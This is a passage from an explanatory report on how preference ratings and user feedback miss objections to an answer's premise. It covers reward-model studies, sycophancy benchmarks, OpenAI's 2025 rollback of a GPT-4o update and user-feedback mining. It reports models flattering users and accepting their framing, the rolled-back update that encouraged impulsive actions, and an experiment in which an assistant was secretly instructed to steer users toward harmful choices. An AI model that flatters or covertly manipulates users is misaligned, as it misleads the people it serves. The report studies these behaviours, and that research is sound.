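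So far the developer has lost information but hasn't concluded anything false. A false conclusion becomes likely if someone treats the shopkeeper's vote for A as a choice from all the plans a town might consider.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of mistake in robots that learn from people. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot programmed to assume she saw both would infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The choice set is the set of options a person is actually choosing among, and it is misspecified when the learning system uses a different set.

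The shopkeeper's vote can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer thinks a rater is equally likely to have the commuter's scores or the shopkeeper's, and then sees the rater vote for A.

1. If the developer correctly assumes that the options were A and B, both kinds of rater would pick A with probability 0.73. The vote is no evidence either way, and the odds stay even.
2. If the developer wrongly assumes that C was also on offer, someone with the commuter's scores would pick A with probability 0.71, and someone with the shopkeeper's with probability 0.05. The developer should then be about 94% sure that the rater wants faster traffic.

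In the second case the developer is confidently wrong about the shopkeeper, and every similar vote adds to the confidence.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grids where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They measured regret, the reward lost because the robot learned from the wrong choice set. Median regret was zero, so the mistake often did no harm. When the robot's assumed set contained everything the simulated person could choose plus a better option, average regret was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the assumed set also left out some of the person's real options. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst option in the assumed set, and the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

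The simulations were based on demonstrated routes, not votes between answers. Freedman and colleagues note that the choice set in a comparison is the options shown, and the Bradley-Terry formula reflects this correctly, since it compares A only with B. The mistake lies in how people then use the votes. Rho and Lee observe that researchers often treat the chosen answer as desirable, when the vote shows only that it beat the alternative. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, one of the training methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, teaches a model to imitate the winner directly. If A wins, the model learns to recommend turning lanes, even if every rater disliked the idea.

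### What would weaken the argument

In practice, a reward model learns from many prompts at once and scores an unseen answer by its resemblance to others. The coverage argument instead treats votes about Main Street as the only evidence on how to score C. If raters elsewhere preferred plans for quieter streets, C might get a sensible score without appearing on the form. That score would reflect real evidence about what people want, though from other raters and about other streets. Christian and colleagues' finding that more data can narrow inherited gaps also suggests that the model's guesses improve with wider coverage.

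More varied candidate answers would weaken the argument more directly. If the shopkeeper saw A and C, he could pick C, and an ordinary vote would carry his preference into training. The Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons collected partly on this principle. Raters chose among four answers. In the first turn of each conversation, the model wrote three of them to differ from one another.

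But a varied set of answers helps only if one of them contains the missing premise, and even the varied sets in Zhang and colleagues' test often lacked an answer reflecting traditional or survival values. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking models for originality made metaphors more varied by several measures, without a significant rise in the number of distinct ideas. Similarly, a request for four different plans for Main Street could easily produce four plans for moving cars.

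Comparing answers to different prompts could recover some of the missing information about how high or low each rater scores an answer. If the commuter and the shopkeeper each compared answer A with a passable pasta recipe that both would score at 0, the commuter would pick A about 88% of the time and the shopkeeper about 27%, so their records would no longer match.

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt comparisons, using an existing reward model in place of human raters. Reward models trained on these comparisons did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the same-prompt answers were close in quality. The researchers argue that this is because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes it easier for an error-prone rater to pick the better one.

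That measures quality more accurately, but the experiment included no disputed premises. If the shopkeeper prefers the recipe, the developer learns that he has a low opinion of answer A, but not whether he objects to its aim or its prose. Real raters might also struggle to say whether a traffic plan is better than a recipe.

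## What do ratings miss about framing?

Nobody has counted how often raters object to a framing that all the candidate answers share. The closest studies measure related things, such as how often models accept a user's premise. The clearest sign that a missing option can hide people's views comes from a survey about self-driving cars.

### How often models accept a user's premise

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ELEPHANT, a test of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. The test uses 3,027 requests for personal advice, mostly from Reddit, each paired with a person's answer. Eight models answered the requests, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer accepted or challenged the request's premises. The models accepted the premises in 90% of answers, compared with 60% for people. A later paper, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu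 and colleagues, 2026), extended the comparison to 11 models, which accepted the premises in 88% of answers.

One request came from a longboarder who wanted to become more fearless after some bad falls and a near miss with a car. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. The person replied that fear is "a valuable friend, and a good ally".

Accepting a premise is often the right thing to do. Someone who asks how to get back money they lent probably just needs help asking for it. The human rate of 60% is therefore a point of comparison, not a target. The first version of the study gives examples of bad challenges. In one, a woman learned from her boyfriend's licence that he had lied about his age for almost a year. A person told her to run. GPT-4o, instructed to challenge premises, asked whether the blame was entirely his and why the age gap bothered her so much. The test counts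 that as a challenge because it doesn't grade the quality of challenges.

The later version added cases in which the user's premise was more doubtful:

- In 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, models accepted the writer's framing about 81% of the time, and the top human comments 47%. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, at 26%.
- In 3,777 statements with shaky assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time.
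- In 1,591 conflicts told once from each side, models accepted both sides' framing 76% of the time.

The last result suggests that models often adopt whichever framing they receive. However, GPT-4o wrote the second side of each story, and its versions may not resemble what a real opponent would write.

All of these premises came from the user. ELEPHANT does not score premises that the model itself introduces, as in the Main Street answers. No one in the study rejected an answer. ELEPHANT measures what models write, and a separate analysis of preference data covers what raters chose.

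### Do raters care about framing?

Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets and compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones. Preferred answers were more emotionally validating and more indirect, but preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing.

Raters may not care about framing, or the two answers in a pair may seldom differ in it. The later version reports that, in similar data, 18% of preferred answers and 19% of rejected ones accept the framing, which fits either explanation. Out of every 100 pairs, both answers might accept the framing in 18 and only the rejected answer in one, so raters would almost never have seen a difference. Alternatively, exactly one answer might accept the framing in 37 pairs, with that answer preferred in 18 and rejected in 19. Raters would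 then have seen plenty of differences without favouring either kind of answer. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how often raters preferred the accepting answer when only one of the two accepted the framing, and the averages don't show that.

The figures are also puzzlingly low, since the same measure gave 88% for models' answers to the benchmark's advice requests. The datasets contain different questions and answers from different models, which may explain some of the gap. The labels in this comparison may also be reversed, though this is a guess. The rates would then be 82% and 81%, which are closer to 88% and still nearly equal.

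Cheng and colleagues report more useful evidence in an appendix to the later version. They also analyzed 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project, and again found no overall difference, with 55% of both preferred and rejected answers accepting the framing. But half the pairs came from conversations about being helpful and half from conversations about avoiding harm, and the difference between preferred and rejected answers ran in opposite directions in the two halves.

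| Pairs from HH-RLHF | Preferred answers that accept the framing | Rejected answers that accept the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 79% | 60% |
| Harmless half | 31% | 49% |
| Both together | 55% | 55% |

The gaps imply that at least 19% of the helpful pairs and 18% of the harmless pairs contain one answer that accepts the framing and one that doesn't. Raters' choices did vary with framing, but two opposite patterns cancelled out, producing the overall tie in this dataset.

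That doesn't prove that raters cared about framing itself. Cheng and colleagues think the harmless result is probably due to refusals. A model that declines to help with something dangerous also challenges the user's premise, and a rater may reward it simply for being safe. The helpful half has a similar problem. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the best TV show for a three-year-old. The preferred answer offers to help and asks what the child already watches, while the rejected one says that some people might not recommend TV at all. The rater may have disliked the challenge, or may just have noticed that the rejected answer recommends nothing.

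There is some evidence that answers to ordinary advice requests seldom differ in framing. When Cheng and colleagues prepared data for a later experiment, they dropped every question on which all the models had the same label. Their counts imply that this removed about 62% of the advice requests for framing, compared with 44% for emotional validation and 25% for indirectness. A rater shown any two of those models' answers would therefore have seen no difference in framing at least 62% of the time. The narrow range of values in candidate answers, discussed above, also supports this. But the same rule removed only about 3% of the Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, so how often raters see a real choice of framing seems to depend heavily on the question.

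On balance, the HH-RLHF figures show that raters' choices sometimes vary with framing. It is plausible but unproven that the advice pairs contain few differences in framing.

Cheng and colleagues later tested whether better pairs would be enough. They built pairs in which one answer accepted the framing and the other challenged it, then trained a small Llama model on them with direct preference optimization. The model still accepted framings about as often as before. One possible reason is that the pairs didn't always reward a challenge. If the human answer to an advice request had accepted the framing, the accepting answer counted as better, so the model had to learn when a challenge was appropriate, which is harder than learning to challenge more. Ratings also may not be the main reason models accept framings, since *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that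 sycophancy was largely in place before preference training.

### What disagreement between raters leaves out

If people have different ideas about what a question is for, they should sometimes disagree about which answer is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the causes of such disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five raters each, including pairs that the public version omits because raters disagreed so much. After setting aside pairs on which every rater chose a tie or only a slight preference, the team found that raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

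The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three researchers labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the list consistently, and their agreement was moderate. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
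| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Rejected premises have no row of their own, but they may be counted in two of the other rows. An ambiguous task is one that the two answers interpret differently, and how people interpret a task is part of its framing. For example, when a user told a model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described a server and the other behaved like one. Raters who disagree about that pair disagree about what the user was asking for, without necessarily thinking that either interpretation rests on a bad premise.

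The row for two refusals comes closer to covering objections to a premise, though the premise again comes from the user. In its example, the user asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer says that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression. The other apologises and says that the question's assumption is wrong. The scheme classifies both as refusals, so correcting a premise counts as refusing to answer. That makes sense for a study of disagreement, but it means the 20% figure combines disputes over a premise with disputes over how politely a model should decline.

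The study also excludes the Main Street case, because the researchers looked only at disagreements and the commuter and the shopkeeper both picked answer A. Their pair would also have been set aside if both had called it a tie. High agreement between raters is therefore not evidence that they accept the framing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether reward models reflect raters' doubts. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed on a winner, Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model, gave the answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the average was still 76%. Some of those ties may have been between two good answers and others between two bad ones, but in either case the model produced a fairly confident preference that most of the raters didn't have.

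### When both answers are bad

Yeh and colleagues studied pairs of responses in which raters had to pick a winner, and let new raters say that neither deserved to win. They first compared the choices in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight well-regarded reward models. On about a quarter of the pairs, at most three of the eight models gave the higher score to the response the original rater chose.

To find out why, they drew 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement, and gave each pair to three people. These people could choose either answer, "both are good" or "both are bad", and had to explain their choice. Those who chose one of the two new options almost always gave detailed reasons. The researchers then used the labels and explanations to identify six sources of unreliable feedback:

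1. The original rater made a clear mistake.
2. The question was a matter of taste.
3. Raters used different criteria.
4. Raters used the same criteria but set the bar at different heights.
5. Both answers made harmful suggestions.
6. Both answers were misinformed or irrelevant.

Of the pairs where most of the new raters called both answers bad, 39% had harmful suggestions in both answers, 36% had misinformation or irrelevance in both, and the other 25% involved different criteria. These percentages cover only the "both are bad" pairs, and they come from a small sample in which the rarest level of agreement had as much weight as the most common, so they can't be used to estimate how many pairs in HH-RLHF have two bad answers.

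Still, the original records listed a winner for every one of these pairs. With the new option, raters rejected both answers, which the old form did not allow, and explained why. Yeh and colleagues suggest that such pairs also explain some of the disagreement among reward models, which also could not reject both answers.

Most of the recorded reasons sound like response-level rejections, but some could be premise-level. If a user asks for help with something cruel and both answers provide it, a rater may call both harmful because they accept the user's aim. Similarly, the shopkeeper might call a turning lane "irrelevant" because it has nothing to do with what he thinks the street needs. The published categories group his complaint with factual errors, and only the written explanations could separate them.

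### Good ratings and uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in the company's tests but made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling the update back on 28 April and described what had happened in a post the following month, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

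Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy to check this. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision.

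The update had also introduced a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that this signal and the update's other changes had together probably weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The testers were uneasy about the model's general manner rather than the premise of a particular answer, so this is not a recorded case of someone rejecting a premise. It does show how an objection supported only by a description can lose to an argument supported by numbers. An extra button would also not help when the user shares the answer's premise. A user who is angry with his brother may sincerely give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes his side, because the premise is his own. The people most likely to object, such as the brother, never see the rating form.

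### The option missing from the Moral Machine

The best-known dispute about a missing option concerns the Moral Machine, an online survey whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to the site saw a self-driving car that was bound to kill one of two groups, and chose which group it should spare. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex and social status. The team collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. People tended to spare the young over the old and, less strongly, women over men and high-status people over low-status people.

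In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that visitors to the Moral Machine website had no way to say that a car should ignore age, sex and status. In their own studies, they added an option to treat the different people equally, and most participants chose it. They concluded that the apparent wish for unequal treatment had come from the forced choice, and that people overwhelmingly want self-driving cars to treat human lives equally.

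Awad and colleagues defended their experiment in a published reply, and there is a good case for the original method. The scenarios varied many features at random, so visitors who ignored sex would have spared men and women about equally often, and the estimated preference would have been zero. It wasn't zero, so sex must have influenced some decisions. An indirect method can also detect leanings that people would be embarrassed to admit, whereas people may choose an option labelled as equal treatment because it makes them look good. That option may also let them avoid the dilemma, because the car still has to hit somebody.

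But a person's leaning can differ from their view of what the rule should be. Someone might spare the younger pedestrian when forced to pick and still think that no manufacturer should program a car to compare ages. Equal treatment is also workable, since a car could brake in its lane or follow another policy that doesn't depend on who is in the way. In 2017, a German government ethics commission recommended prohibiting decisions based on personal features such as age and sex.

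Both sets of results can therefore be accurate. The Moral Machine measured which way people lean if a car must discriminate, and Bigman and Gray measured whether people want it to. It would be a mistake to use the Moral Machine results to decide whether people want cars to discriminate, and a developer might make the same mistake with votes between two traffic plans.

This is the closest parallel to the Main Street case, because every available choice shared a premise and the new option rejected that premise specifically. The researchers would have learned much less from a "Both are bad" option. The parallel is limited, though, because the participants were judging an imaginary emergency that most people have never thought about, and the premise was prominent enough for critics to name it in advance. Someone designing a form for millions of chatbot questions can't write a separate third option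 for each.

### What people object to when they can explain

Disabled people's judgments of AI-written text show that a rating can miss an objection to a premise nobody has named in advance. In the 2023 study *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."*, Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a dialogue model about disability, then annotated and discussed its answers. Participants rarely called the answers blatantly offensive, but they objected to familiar stereotypes, such as stories that present disabled people as inspiring simply for living their lives or that give the important role to an able-bodied rescuer.

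Many of these objections are to a premise. A story about a wheelchair user whose trip to the shops inspires her neighbours rests on the premise that an ordinary errand is remarkable when a disabled person does it. Livelier writing would not fix that. If participants had been asked only whether the story was offensive, they would often have truthfully answered no, and the record would have shown no problem. They could explain the problem because they had time to talk and had seen the same stereotypes elsewhere.

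The model is several generations out of date, so the study doesn't show how often current assistants write such things. *"Cold, Calculated, and Condescending"*, a 2025 study, suggests that the gap in judgment had not closed. Mahika Phutane and colleagues gathered 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people, then asked AI models and 190 people to rate how toxic and how ableist the comments were and explain why. The people also assessed the models' explanations. The models underestimated toxicity compared with disabled participants. Their explanations identified some of the bias, but participants found that they lacked nuance, made wrong assumptions and sounded judgmental.

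This matters for premises because developers increasingly use models as judges, as Cheng and colleagues did with GPT-4o. A model that misses what disabled people find wrong with a comment may also miss it in a candidate answer. But the comments in this study came from social media, and many were openly hostile, unlike a polite answer based on a bad assumption.

Neither study compared a person's objections in conversation with the same person's choices between two answers, so the studies don't show how many objections would be lost if only the choices were recorded. Focus group participants were also invited to look for problems with how a model talks about disability. Raters working through a queue of unrelated questions might notice fewer of these problems, or notice them but have no reason to mention them.

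## What do users say when they reject an assistant's framing?

In a chat, a user can object to a premise just by saying so. Researchers now search conversations for such messages and use them as training data. But their schemes group these objections with factual corrections and requests for detail, and most of the schemes ignore users who leave without replying.

### Finding feedback in ordinary conversations

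Suppose the shopkeeper asks a chatbot what the town should do about Main Street and gets answer A. Whatever he types next may show what he thought of it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, define feedback of this kind as any part of a user's message that refers to the model's last answer. They sort it into five categories:

1. Repeat or Rephrase: the user asks for the same thing again, as if starting over.
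2. Make Aware with Correction: the user says the model was wrong and explains the error or how to fix it ("No, I wanted...").
3. Make Aware without Correction: the user says only that the model was wrong ("That's incorrect").
4. Ask for Clarification: the user asks for something the answer should have included, or checks it ("Was it like that?").
5. Positive Feedback: the user thanks the model or says it did well.

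One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 models. After removing offensive and non-English conversations, she had 223 left, 77 of which included feedback. Those 77 contained 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 complaints without a correction and 9 positive remarks.

A million chats were too many to read by hand, so the team gave a language model the five definitions and asked it to copy out and label any feedback. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model picked out 134 passages. Only 58 of these were among the 101 the researcher had marked, and 38 of those also had the right category. The team still ran the model on the whole collection and got 173,859 examples.

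This method depends heavily on its list of categories. When the team removed the list and asked only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the researcher's. Such a model is unlikely to identify rejected premises if no category describes them.

None of the five does. They separate repeating, correcting and asking, but not the things a user might be objecting to. An annotator would probably place three possible replies from the shopkeeper like this:

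| The shopkeeper's reply | Likely category | A response-level complaint in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| "No, the street shouldn't be for cars in the first place." | Make Aware with Correction | "No, we already have a turning lane." |
| "What should the town do about Main Street for people on foot?" | Repeat or Rephrase | The same question, reworded because the model misread it |
| "Why do you assume we want faster traffic?" | Ask for Clarification | "How much would the new signals cost?" |

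The third reply is the most seriously misread. Don-Yehiya and colleagues take a request for clarification as a sign that the answer was heading in the right direction, but the shopkeeper means the opposite. When they trained a model on negative feedback, they used only the two "make aware" categories, which they expected to carry the strongest signal. So only his first reply would have counted against answer A, and it would have marked the answer as bad without passing on his reason. The extracted examples do include the user's own words, so a researcher could still look for premises in them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes some newer methods that do train on the wording of the message.

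Other schemes record less detail. *WildReward* (2026) describes a dataset of about 186,000 examples, with users' reactions graded by satisfaction and most of the ambiguous ones excluded. It also warns that users often react badly when a model is right to refuse a request, so their annoyance is weak evidence about the quality of the answer.

### Is the feedback any use?

Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from training on answers that users praised. The 2024 study reported that a model trained this way beat the original model 78% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. But the original had never been trained to chat, and training it on randomly chosen conversations instead gave 75%, so selecting praised answers added only three percentage points.

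In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took 1,000 LMSYS conversations in which a user had complained, and used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write two new answers to each question. They gave it the original answer and the complaint for one, and only the question for the other. When a reward model compared the two answers given only the question, the answer written with the complaint scored higher 19% of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, that answer scored higher 48% of the time, which is still no better than chance.

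Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on the new answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short test questions, training on answers written with the complaint produced better results in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it produced worse results in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. They also found users praising models for complying with harmful requests.

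Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is fine and the comparisons are at fault. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They collected 1,000 answers that real users had complained about. They also planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping a cause with its effect, and had a model write short complaints about them.
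2. A model revised each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. They tried a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B.
3. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and checked whether each revision had dealt with it.
4. The judge then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

On the real conversations, the large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The small model fixed it in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without it. Yet in head-to-head comparisons, the judge preferred the revisions made without the complaint.

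Sometimes that preference is reasonable, because both revisions may have fixed the problem. So the team isolated the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed it. For the large model, the judge chose the fixed answer in 34% of these cases and the unfixed one in 63%. For the small model, it chose the fixed answer in 54%.

The team's explanation is that revisions made without a complaint tend to improve style, which the judge rewards, and that a model is worse at spotting faults it couldn't have fixed alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions of planted errors, it picked the fixed answer 88% of the time if it could have fixed the error unaided, and 72% if it had needed the complaint. If the same holds for premises, which nobody has tested, a judge that wouldn't have identified the aim of faster traffic as a problem may give little credit to a revised answer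 that drops it.

The figures from real conversations are shaky because they depend on the judge's verdicts in step 3. The team checked a sample of those verdicts by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. Some of the judge's apparent failures may therefore be cases in which the supposedly fixed answer wasn't fixed, although kappa can also be low when nearly every case gets the same label. The planted errors are firmer evidence, and on those the judge chose the only fixed answer just 55% of the time for the large model.

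The team also filtered the real complaints. They wanted feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, so they had a model discard whatever was "purely subjective" or specific to one user, and it kept 47.9%. Their example is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The filter could easily discard "The street shouldn't be for cars" too. It is sensible not to retrain a model for everyone on one person's diet, but we may learn very little from the 89% about objections like the shopkeeper's.

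Although their titles suggest less agreement, both teams found that a judge that isn't shown the complaint favours answers written without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain this better, since their judge could recognise a fix once it was shown what the user had wanted. Their account doesn't explain the 48%, where the reward model was given the complaint. That result is possibly because GPT-4o-mini was given the weak original answer along with the complaint and carried over some of its faults, whereas the rival answer was written from scratch. The 2026 experiment avoids this problem by providing the original answer both times. But it tested only revisions, not training, so it doesn't overturn the poor WildBench results.

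### What people told a manipulative assistant

An experiment on manipulation provides the most detailed count of how people push back. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people in the United States asked an AI assistant for advice. The assistant had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions for a person who asked about managing money. An interface called DISARM interrupted 238 of them after the assistant's third reply to warn that the assistant could be manipulative, and then labelled its manipulative messages. These participants moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the assistant was pushing, compared with 15.3 points for the other participants.

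The researchers then sorted all 1,927 messages from the 238 warned participants into 16 kinds. A message could have more than one label.

| Kind of reply | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative reply | 747 | 38.8% |
| Questioning the assistant's logic | 244 | 12.7% |
| Saying the advice doesn't fit the user's situation or values | 232 | 12.0% |
| Asking for something more specific | 228 | 11.8% |
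| Short, low-effort reply | 195 | 10.1% |
| Declining a suggestion or setting a boundary | 127 | 6.6% |
| Asking for another perspective | 106 | 5.5% |
| Expressing disbelief | 104 | 5.4% |
| Giving a counterexample | 76 | 3.9% |
| Pointing out a pattern of bias or steering | 61 | 3.2% |
| Asking whether the assistant is manipulating them | 22 | 1.1% |
| Asking for sources or proof | 21 | 1.1% |
| Telling it to stop using an argument or framing | 19 | 1.0% |
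| Expressing discomfort | 19 | 1.0% |
| Hostility | 13 | 0.7% |
| Telling it to stop manipulating | 8 | 0.4% |

Smith and colleagues use "framing" to mean a tone or style of argument, so a command to stop using a framing is less similar to the shopkeeper's objection than it sounds. Their example is "could you stop pushing the paid apps". Someone who asks for another perspective, such as "what are the other ways?", might accept the aim and want a different method. The closest match to the shopkeeper's objection is the 12% of messages in which users said the advice didn't fit their situation or values. This group includes both "I can't afford that", which rejects the response, and "That isn't what I care about", which rejects a premise.

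These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The assistant had a hidden harmful aim and the interface marked phrases to distrust, so participants had far more reason to object than someone reading about turning lanes. The count also includes messages sent before the warning, so it probably understates how often people resisted after it.

Still, 40.5% of the messages showed no resistance, and people disputed the assistant's claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives. Participants who went along more often also tended to move further towards the assistant's aim (a correlation of 0.28), so some of that cooperation was probably real acceptance rather than unspoken objection.

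### How models react to a challenge

If the shopkeeper does object, the assistant's next reply affects whether his objection leads anywhere. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 2,310 scripted challenges to 14 models. They used six kinds:

- Factual correction disputes whether a claim is true ("That's completely false").
- An evidence challenge disputes its grounds ("That's baseless").
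- A competence challenge disputes the model's knowledge or ability ("Your reasoning is flawed").
- An established-knowledge challenge says the answer contradicts what experts in the field accept.
- A role challenge disputes the model's right to advise ("You're not qualified to advise on this").
- An accountability challenge says the advice could do harm.

None of these challenges targets the aim behind a piece of advice. A user who makes the role challenge rejects the premise that the model is a proper source of advice, but may still agree that traffic should move faster. The shopkeeper could make an accountability challenge if he thinks fast traffic endangers pedestrians, but "That advice could cause real harm" could just as well be an objection to a badly designed turning lane.

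Models apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those still kept the claim. Models softened the claim in 18% of replies, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. When the task was to give advice, the role challenge caused the largest drop in the share of replies that kept the claim, 6.7 percentage points, while asking for evidence raised that share by 9.4 points.

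The models were often right to keep their claims, since about 96% of their first answers to factual questions were correct and the scripts challenged them regardless. In the advice case, the shopkeeper needs the model to replace its plan, which is rare, because a softened plan would still aim for faster traffic. His chances are probably better than 1.5%, though, because "It should be for people on foot" gives the model an alternative, which the scripted challenges did not.

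The empty apologies also complicate feedback collection. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggested in 2024 that when a user rephrases a request, developers could treat the model's second answer as better than its first and train on the pair. If the second answer is an apology followed by the same plan, the model learns from that pair to apologise.

### The people who leave

Someone who thinks an assistant has missed the point may close the window instead of replying. Of the million LMSYS conversations, only 334,319 had a second message from the user, and the rest couldn't contain feedback by the 2024 definition. Many of those users presumably got what they wanted, and others were trying the models out, but their records look the same as those of people who gave up.

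The 2024 scheme adapted an older one with a category called "Ignore and Continue", for users who carry on without mentioning an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped this category because it marks an absence of feedback and makes sense only if someone has already identified the error. Similarly, *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that treats silence, or moving on without comment, as no clear verdict. This is a reasonable way to avoid false conclusions, but it means the system learns nothing from people who object silently.

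*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) includes a category for changing the topic or abandoning the task, and the system can check whether the customer eventually bought something. This gives online shops an advantage over cases like advice about a street, where there is no purchase to check.

Users who run into trouble often try to fix it. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, found active attempts at repair in 72.9% of those with friction. But a chat that ends after one fluent answer about signal timing may show no friction. Some users also restarted the conversation. If the shopkeeper does that and asks a new question about pavements, his objection shows only when the two chats are compared, so a program that reads one chat at a time will miss it. Others rarely respond at all. "I don't give AI feedback," said one participant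 in *Feedback by Design* (2026).

Users who don't complain could skew the record as well as shrink it. Suppose 400 people dislike an answer, 300 because of its quality and 100 because of its premise. Half of the first group complain, since they expect a better version, but only a fifth of the second group do, because they think the assistant's whole approach is wrong. The log then has 150 complaints about quality and 20 about the premise, so premises account for 12% of the complaints but 25% of the dissatisfaction. Premise objections could instead be overrepresented if people who feel strongly about a premise, such as what a street is for, are the most eager to argue.

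No study here measures which is more common. The DISARM experiment couldn't measure this because participants had to send at least seven messages. Smith and colleagues recommend that future studies let participants leave at any time, and that researchers record when and why they do.

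## How can a rejected premise be told apart from a weak answer or a careless vote?

Someone who builds a dataset can tell a rejected premise from a weak answer or a careless vote by changing one thing at a time and asking the rater again. A rater who rejects a premise should turn down a better answer that keeps it but accept a good answer with a premise they share. None of the studies below ran that whole test on AI feedback, but they show that a "neither" vote can mean many other things. Researchers in two older fields, polling and environmental economics, have argued for decades about similar responses.

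### Five reasons to vote "neither"

Suppose the Main Street form now has a "neither" button, and five people press it. The taxpayer wants faster traffic but thinks both plans are badly worked out. The commuter would have accepted answer A a year ago but has since used better assistants and expects more. A visitor who has never seen the town has no opinion and wants to get past the question. A tired rater presses the button without reading. The shopkeeper presses it because he doesn't think the street is for cars.

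The five votes are identical, but the voters should behave differently afterwards.

| Reason for the vote | The same pair comes back later | Answer A improves but keeps its aim | A good answer has a different aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answers | "Neither" again | Accepts it | Accepts it only if the new aim suits her |
| Higher standards | "Neither" again, and more often as time passes | Accepts it if it improves enough | Accepts it only if it is very good and the aim suits her |
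| No opinion | The vote may well change | Hard to predict | Hard to predict |
| Haste | The vote changes, or the same button every time | Makes little difference | Makes little difference |
| Rejected premise | "Neither" again | Still rejects it | Accepts it if he shares the new aim |

Real votes can mix these reasons. The shopkeeper may be tired too.

### Rising standards

The best evidence on higher standards comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can vote "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same. The models were either dated versions that companies publish as fixed or models with fixed, openly available weights.

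They describe a vote with a simple threshold model. The voter sees two answers of perceived quality q(A) and q(B) and has a threshold r, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

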